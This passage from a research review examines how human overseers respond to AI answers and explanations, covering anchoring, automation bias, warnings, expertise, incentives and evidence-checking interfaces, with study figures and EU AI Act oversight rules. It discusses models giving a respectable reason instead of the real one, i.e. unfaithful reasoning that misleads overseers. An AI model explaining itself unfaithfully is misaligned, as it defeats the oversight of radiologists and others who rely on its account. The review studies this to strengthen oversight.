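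The omitted cause is hard to find too. Asking the model is unreliable, since the models that Hao and colleagues questioned often gave a respectable reason instead of the real one. Rerunning the model without the referral note gives better evidence, but someone has to suspect the note first, and the patient's age, the name of the ward or the wording of the request could matter just as much. A single changed draft also proves little, because a model's output can vary between runs. Testing 20 possible influences with ten runs each, plus ten runs of the original prompt, would take 210 runs for one scan and would still miss any influence that wasn't on the list.

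## Does seeing the AI's answer first fix the judgment, whatever is said afterwards?

Overseers who are warned about an AI's reasoning still see its answer. The answer can pull their judgment towards it even if they ignore the reasons, because people tend to stay near the first number or answer they see. Psychologists call this anchoring, and warnings have had limited success against it. Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer can reduce their agreement with the AI, but often both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

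### The wheel of fortune

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) retells the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 said 25%, and those who had seen 65 said 45%. The anchoring index expresses this gap as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

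anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the two figures are medians, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. It would be 0 if the wheel had no effect and 1 if people's estimates differed by as much as the wheel's two numbers.

When the anchor is a number from a spun wheel, any index above 0 is a mistake. But people should adjust their estimates in response to an AI that is usually right, so an index of 0.36 could be too high or too low for its advice.

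Believing that a number is random doesn't remove its effect on a guess. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) had students draw what they believed was a random number from a bag. Every student in the anchored groups drew 1,930, and these students then gave higher estimates of how many countries belong to the United Nations than students without a number did.

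### Warning people about anchoring

In a later experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. All had said they knew little about this. Before estimating, most received a high ID number and judged whether it was above or below the number of doctors.

Seven groups also read a warning. The vaguest warning was that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers. Others said that large numbers push estimates up, and some of these added that the ID number might do so here. The timing ranged from before the students saw the number to after they had given an estimate, which they could then change.

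| | Average estimate of the number of doctors |
|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 |
| ID number, before any warning | 745 |
| Warned that large numbers raise estimates (three groups) | 487 to 539 |
| Warned, wrongly, that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |

The figure of 745 comes from the students who read the warning only after estimating. They then lowered their estimates significantly, but every group with an ID number, warned or not, still gave significantly higher estimates than the group without one.

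Wilson and colleagues call the warnings unsuccessful, which is fair if success means removing the effect. But on these averages, only 51% to 61% of the effect remained after the three correct warnings. That reduction is uncertain because the groups with an ID number didn't differ significantly from one another in pairwise tests. However, students who read that large numbers lower estimates gave higher answers than the three groups who read the opposite, so the students were probably trying to correct for the number.

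The students knew which way to correct but not how far. They also misjudged how much the number had affected them. Those who said it had no effect still gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 in the group given no number. An overseer's assurance that the AI's answer made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

A warning may work better against anchors that people think of themselves than against anchors they are given. For example, someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start from that of water and adjust downwards. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, found that a warning increased the adjustment from such starting points but not from numbers the researchers had supplied. An AI's answer is a supplied anchor, so a warning may not reduce its influence, though the experiment had only 48 participants.

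Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* argues for discarding the current version of that account. Others propose that people search their memory for reasons the anchor might be right. If so, an AI's explanation could strengthen the anchor by supplying those reasons.

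### Judging before or after the AI

The order in which people see the evidence and the AI's answer should not change their conclusion, so researchers can test for anchoring on AI advice by varying that order.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues gave 150 people three criminal cases to judge. Each had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half judged each case before seeing a fictitious AI's assessment, which they could then confirm or change. The others saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the assessment off the screen. In the third case, the AI contradicted the witnesses.

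| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment, with the AI's answer off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's answer | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Ended with the AI's wrong answer | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Ended with "medium" | 43.2% | 46.1% |

The first row compares people who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong answer with people who had, so it measures the harm that answer did and is weaker evidence for judging first than it looks. The second row better tests whether an early judgment protects people once they see the AI's answer. Its 9-point advantage could easily be chance, as the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage.

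In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging before seeing the AI's answers gave even less protection. With the AI's answers on the screen, 31.3% of those who judged first were right on all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's answers first.

Few people in the first experiment adopted the AI's wrong answer. Most of those marked wrong had chosen "medium" instead. Agudo and colleagues treat this as harm to accuracy, but becoming less certain may be sensible after learning that another assessor disagrees. A radiologist who answered "medium" might look at the scan again, as a hospital would want.

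In ordinary use, officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with how often people accepted the fictitious AI's errors, because it also covers cases where the tool is right.

### Gains on wrong answers, losses on right ones

Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was correct on 75% of the meals, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds.

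The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong | Meals where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Answer first, click or wait | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

The delays greatly improved decisions on meals where the AI was wrong, though people without any AI did even better on them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people apparently lost about 5 points on the much more common meals where the AI was right. On these rough figures, the delays would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. A hospital whose drafts are 97% correct might still accept lower overall accuracy to avoid missing a bleed.

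The table pools the three kinds of delay, which didn't differ significantly from one another. Committing to an answer may therefore have no benefit beyond making people stop and think.

### Radiologists who commit first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's results together with each image. The other group recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's results, and could then revise those findings.

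The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a finding when the AI disagreed. This suggests that they were generally more reluctant to accept the AI's results, rather than better at telling which were right. They may have anchored on their own first answers.

Seeing the AI's results first helped the radiologists only marginally. The AI was more accurate than they were, so the gain could have been considerable, but those who saw its results first also accepted some of its errors. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, which is somewhat reassuring for head scans, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

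Committing first didn't make the radiologists take longer overall, which surprised Fogliato and colleagues. One possible reason is that people who rarely revise their findings spend little time on the second step. But radiologists who committed first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Since an overseer's options include investigating further, this effect could cancel some of the benefit of an independent first look.

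Earlier studies, mostly of non-experts, had mixed results on whether committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer makes a difference. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which committing first slightly improved people's predictions and another that found no difference in anchoring or performance.

With a chatbot, the overseer's first answer can also influence the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial, some physicians used a custom version of GPT from the start. Others worked through the case alone first, then gave the system both the case and their own answers for a second opinion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that earlier scores make a model's evaluations less independent, so a model that has read the physician's diagnosis may agree partly because of it. A hospital could avoid this by generating the AI's answer from the case alone and hiding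 it until the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

### The answer and the argument for it

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer keeps the answer from shaping that initial judgment, but it doesn't make the AI's explanation any less persuasive. Suppose the radiologist examines the scan alone, records a suspected bleed, and then opens the draft that says "no acute haemorrhage". The draft's six lines of reasoning might still convince the radiologist that the bright patch was an artefact.

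The hiring experiment suggests that seeing the AI's answer first does fix the judgment, since participants decided first and the AI's reasoning still raised their agreement with it. When Bo and colleagues removed the direct answer from the AI's advice, people took less of both the helpful and the unhelpful advice on the logic questions. Removing the answer may have weakened its anchoring effect, but it also made people work out what the argument supported, and that extra thought could explain the result.

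Researchers would have to vary both the order and the explanation to separate anchoring from persuasion. They could measure anchoring by the effect of order on people who see only the AI's answer, and persuasion by how much an explanation increases agreement among people who have already committed to their own answer. None of the experiments above makes both comparisons. Agudo and colleagues' AI gave no reasons, the veterinary AI gave only confidence scores, everyone who saw the meal suggestions also saw explanations, and everyone in the hiring experiment committed first.

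Committing to an answer early gives people a judgment of their own but no reason to doubt the explanation they read next, so it can't replace a warning about unfaithfulness.

### After the AI is switched off

An AI can also influence judgments that people later make without it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI labelled the first 60 samples, and it was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up ten of the 60. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

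In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, the warning was that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| | With the AI, warned | With the AI, not warned | AI off, warned | AI off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
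| Experiment 2 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Experiment 3 also included people who never had the AI's help. They misclassified 4% of these samples in the first phase and 6% in the second. Unwarned people who had used the AI still made four times as many errors as this group after the AI was removed, although the correct answer was visible in the image.

The three experiments together provide better evidence that warnings reduced this carry-over than the third does alone. Warned groups made fewer errors than unwarned groups in all three, and combining the published averages gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points once the AI was off, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 17. In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute infer that the warning protected people because the unwarned group differed significantly from the unassisted group and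 the warned group did not. That doesn't establish a difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and their direct comparison of the two found no significant difference.

Unlike many general warnings, these warnings seem to have helped people reject the AI's errors without also making them reject its correct labels. People made about as few errors on the other samples with a warning as without one. The task probably helped, because anyone who doubted a label could check it by looking at the cells.

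The warnings had less clear effects on new cases. Some of the later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither classification was right. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely than unassisted people to classify these samples in the direction of its bias. In the first two experiments, the warnings did not significantly change this tendency.

The AI in these experiments gave only labels. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer et al., 2024) studied explanations with 160 people. It found that incorrect explanations could teach people flawed reasoning even when the AI's advice was right, and that people then did worse when they later worked without the AI. This may not apply to every unfaithful explanation. Claude's account of carrying the one, for example, was unfaithful but would teach a reader a correct way to add.

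Carry-over from earlier cases also limits how much it helps to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist who has read months of AI drafts that lean towards "no acute haemorrhage" may lean somewhat that way too, even before opening the draft for the next scan.

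## Do training, expertise or incentives help people discount bad explanations?

Most participants in the experiments so far were online volunteers or students who had little to lose from a wrong answer. A radiologist knows the subject, may have taken a course on AI, and can harm a patient by signing a bad report. Any of these differences could make a real overseer harder to mislead. The relevant studies mostly paired wrong answers with persuasive reasons, so they show whether people with training, expertise or something at stake catch an AI's errors, and only indirectly whether they would discount reasoning they knew to be unfaithful.

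### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

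| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound recommendations. If the planted errors affected only the other three cases, the unadjusted gap in top-diagnosis accuracy on those three was about 29 points, and the physicians with flawed recommendations got about 62% of the top diagnoses right. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who read them.

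The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. No participants worked without AI, so the 29-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians working alone would have got 75% of the flawed cases right, only about half of the gap would be harm from bad advice.

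Two studies trained medical students to use or evaluate AI but had no untrained group for comparison, so they can't show whether the training helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites another study in which students trained to evaluate AI output identified its errors with only 56% accuracy, though untrained students might have done worse.

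### Knowing the subject

Being able to tell whether an AI's reasons are good may matter more than taking a course on AI. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students, most of whom couldn't do this. The students had finished their foundational courses but hadn't begun their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw misleading ones that often reasoned from true premises to a wrong conclusion. The results below come from Solan (2026), in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*.

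| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation favoured | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students who read misleading explanations chose the wrong option the explanations favoured on about 64% of all questions, compared with about 20% for students without explanations. Their confidence rose as much as that of students who read correct explanations, and it was about the same whether their answers were right or wrong.

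Without explanations, the students were probably close to guessing. If the questions had five options, guessing would get 20% of them right, and each wrong option would draw a quarter of the wrong answers. Correct explanations hardly helped, which is stranger, since students who simply followed what they read should have followed those too. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option. The trial involved only junior students, so it can't show whether more training would have protected them.

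*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) compared people with different amounts of medical training. The researchers first asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person saw 12 images, and an AI's predictions were right for ten of them. Some also read a language model's explanation of each prediction.

| Change in the public's accuracy after AI help | AI right | AI wrong |
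|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

A separate group of 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition. Correct predictions greatly improved their accuracy, while wrong ones changed it by about two points at most. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points, as the public's did, however much they trusted the AI.

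To compare training levels on the same task, Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if their only correct answers were on cases the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points).

That definition doesn't separate following the AI from not knowing the answer. Participants saw an average of 2.5 cases where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would get all of them wrong about 74% of the time (0.885^2.5), and so could be counted as deferential. The difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect what they knew about skin disease as much as how readily they followed the AI.

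Accuracy had more room to fall in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall |
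|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The fall in accuracy was nearly two-fifths smaller for the most experienced radiologists than for the least experienced, but the most experienced still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is between good and bad advice, so some of the fall comes from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. Even so, this is better evidence than the skin study that expertise offers partial protection. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* provides less clear evidence. Radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the overall difference wasn't significant, and the study grouped new and experienced radiographers together.

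Orson Xu, lead author on the skin study, suggests in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician checks the AI's explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a non-expert may form an opinion from the explanation. If so, expertise should help people most in judging statements about the scan, and hardly at all in noticing an influence that the explanation leaves out.

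### A fault that clinicians could see

Even an explanation that shows what influenced the AI may not help an expert. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and an AI's rating of the likely causes. Without the AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

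The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover it. Predictions from ordinary models raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

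These clinicians knew where the lungs are, but some still diagnosed pneumonia when the heatmap plainly highlighted areas outside them. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians needing to understand heatmaps as well as the medicine. To use the heatmap, a clinician would have to notice the bright patches on the bones, realise that bone density is a clue to age, and conclude that the model's rating was worthless for this patient. A sentence such as "this model diagnoses pneumonia in anyone over 80" would remove the need for those steps and might work better, much as naming the women's colleges seemed to help in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment.

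The result is discouraging for any plan that relies on unaided experts to spot unfaithful written explanations, because these explanations omit the kind of influence that the heatmaps showed. It is weaker evidence about experts who have been told what the problem is.

### Being told about failures and experiencing them

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared warnings with experience of failures. They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could fail, while others also encountered rare failures during training. Those who had encountered failures checked more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's later diagnoses. But the exposure didn't completely stop people from checking too little, and those who do can still follow a wrong diagnosis.

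Experience can also make people too suspicious. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. After seeing it make errors, people distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who had learned why it might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

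A notice that explains why AI reasoning is unfaithful could reassure people when it is meant to warn them. For example, if a hospital tells radiologists that models learn to justify their answers by imitating text that people have written, the radiologists could conclude that somebody understands the fault and has it under control. The disclosures that worked well in earlier experiments described what was wrong with a particular reply or which way the AI was pushing users, rather than only explaining why errors happen.

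Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people base their trust in machines more on experience than on documentation. Their example is a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. The owner can compare the predicted and actual times after every wash, and soon learns much more about how far to trust the display than a notice that it "may be inaccurate" would convey.

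A model's explanation never comes with that comparison. If a second scan shows a bleed, the radiologist learns that the draft was wrong, but not that the referral note influenced it. Experience may even mislead the radiologist. If 97 of 100 drafts are correct, the radiologist nearly always sees tidy reasoning beside a right answer, and may wrongly conclude that the reasoning is why the drafts are accurate. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to win their radiologists' confidence, and a radiologist at work may see thousands.

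Trainers would therefore have to create the experience deliberately. A trainee could read a draft and its reasoning, predict whether the draft would change without the referral note, and then see what the model wrote when rerun without it. After 50 such cases, the trainee would know roughly how often the stated reasons had misled them. This goes further than Lack and colleagues, who want AI-literacy courses to caution people against treating a chain-of-thought as an explanation. No known experiment has compared this kind of practice with such warnings for unfaithful explanations.

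The closest evidence about language models comes from Jones and colleagues' experiment with an assistant that was always wrong. Seeing the right answer after each conversation more than halved how often people came to agree with the assistant. In a separate experiment, the standard ChatGPT warning made no detectable difference to medical students. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, and when an assistant is always wrong, people can succeed by rejecting everything it says. Useful training would have to include cases where the AI is right and its reasoning is faithful, or it might teach people to reject everything the AI says.

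Longer experience with AI might also help, though the evidence is weak. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision for a year. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported better AI literacy, and those who reported better AI literacy tended to score higher for critical thinking. But the students rated themselves and were not randomly assigned to use AI more or less.

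### Paying people to be right

Participants who have nothing at stake may accept an AI's answer just to finish sooner. In some of their five experiments (3,132 participants in total), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money changes this. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

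In one experiment without payment for accuracy, 44% of responses were "I don't know" or similar when people had no AI, compared with 3% when they could consult it. Across the experiments, people without a bonus got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI available. Access to the AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to guess wrongly where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

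In a later experiment with 843 people, half earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Every question came with a reminder of these terms. The last column below is the remainder.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no bonus | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, bonus | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no bonus | 2% | 11% | 87% |
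| AI available, bonus | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The bonus made people with the AI more accurate, but still far less accurate than people without the AI. At these rates, people with both the bonus and the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people with the bonus but no AI.

Part of the improvement came from people asking the AI less often, 4.5 times out of six with the bonus and 5.3 without it. But the bonus doubled accuracy, from 7% to 14%, even in another experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people with money at stake must also have overruled the AI more often. Because the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would have overruled good advice as often.

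Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their confidence ratings fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that people mistakenly believed the AI. If a right answer earns G and a wrong one loses L, answering raises the expected bonus whenever the chance of being right is above L / (G + L), which here is one half. In an experiment with the same bonus, people who could use the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, and anyone who was that confident should have answered. The bonus gave them no information about how often the AI was wrong.

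Participants who followed such bad advice may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues also say that they can't have been. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and many had probably found AI assistants reliable on other subjects. The experiments therefore show how money affects people who have no particular reason to doubt the AI. Money might have a stronger effect on people who have also been warned, since they would have both a reason to doubt the AI and an incentive to act on that doubt. Because these experiments didn't include a warning and the AI gave brief answers instead of detailed explanations, they are only weak evidence of how a warned overseer would respond to six lines of reasoning.

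Other evidence suggests that incentives help but don't solve the problem. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students according to their diagnoses. AI explanations still lowered the students' accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and raised it by 4.3 points when the AI was right. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids. They also cite a 2026 study in which neither incentives nor time pressure stopped people from following an AI that made mistakes.

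A hospital's stakes are much higher than 10 cents, but they are also lopsided. A radiologist who could be sued for missing a bleed, but faces no consequence for an unnecessary second look, has good reason to accept fewer drafts, both good and bad. This could prevent serious harm, but it doesn't mean the radiologist is better at telling good drafts from bad ones.

Clinicians may behave differently with real patients than with written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, so the result doesn't show how physicians would respond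 to a persuasive but wrong assessment.

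## Which oversight designs does the evidence support?

Overseers who distrust a model's reasoning need another way to judge its answer. The best-supported designs let them check the answer against something other than the model's own explanation. The support for each design is partial, because nobody has tested a complete procedure of this kind on people who know that the reasoning may be unfaithful.

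### What developers and the law do now

AI developers have acknowledged the problem in publications such as Anthropic's paper on hints and Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, but many overseers will never read these documents. The standard ChatGPT notice covers errors in general and doesn't mention reasoning. Users usually seem to see only a summary of the reasoning trace, so even a notice about the trace would leave open whether the summary was accurate.

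Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, is more demanding. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording.

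The EU has postponed Article 14. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The head-scan tool would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

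Article 14 doesn't require an explanation to be faithful. It requires suppliers to take account of available "interpretation tools", and a company could presumably offer a reasoning trace as one. People can also be aware of a bias without knowing how far to correct for it, as Wilson and colleagues showed when they warned people about anchoring.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause over-reliance. For example, a hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and a notice from the supplier can't change that. The paper also argues that a duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce.

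### Evidence on the same screen

An overseer who can check an answer directly doesn't need to know how the model reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) watched people do this with an AI fact-checker. Each of the 208 participants reviewed its verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents the AI had used, which people could open on the same screen. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

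One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. The d′ column, which measures discrimination, is calculated from the percentages.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
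| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

A d′ of about 1 is well above the values from Kim and colleagues' factual questions or Palod and colleagues' exam problems. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differed in difficulty and "do more research" is a softer choice than rejection. Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so we can't tell from it how much the documents helped. Kim and colleagues randomly varied whether people got links to sources, and the links helped.

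Explanations made people much less likely to open every document, but not significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict, so they may have saved people some reading with little harm. But these explanations were unusually good, because they pointed to particular passages and the researchers had edited them for quality. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, and people who don't open the documents are the least likely to catch it.

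People also relied on uninformative cues. They used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds were wrong equally often. Some considered a document more credible because it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of all the sources.

Participants who trusted the AI less reported using the documents more and the explanations less. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A warning might therefore help more when people can easily open the evidence and check the AI's claims. This is speculative. Participants rated their trust at the end, so some may have lost it because the documents contradicted the AI. The paper's correlations between trust and use of the AI's verdicts are also puzzling. They are positive for the whole sample but negative within each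 of the three groups, which is close to impossible when the groups' averages are so similar.

The radiologist needs to see the whole scan. A handful of images picked out by the model could leave out relevant evidence, just as a list of six true observations can omit a seventh.

### More evidence, less trust, the same text

Giving people evidence doesn't guarantee that they act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

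Twenty-six researchers at NASA used it to edit an AI-written text of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration. They edited a second text with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source passages. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / word count of the longer version)

Here word edits are the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text, not counting very common words. A score of 1 means the person changed nothing.

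| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly with PaperTrail, while reliance and confidence didn't change significantly. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation (0.06).

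The result is less damning than it seems because the score counts edits rather than improvements. A person who checked every claim and found no problems would look completely reliant. One participant made no edits and spent the time questioning the chatbot to verify its responses. The study was also small. If participants' two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall in reliance of about 8 points to a rise of about 12.

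Participants mostly blamed a lack of time. The researchers had suggested 20 minutes per text, and the system was slow. More than half the participants mentioned the time limit, and one admitted they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Many wanted to read the papers first, although such a tool is supposed to save them that work.

In early trials of Warren and colleagues' fact-checking task, people with no time limit often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a limit and reworded the decision to draw attention back to the AI. For an organisation that wants its overseers to use evidence, giving them enough time may matter more than adding features.

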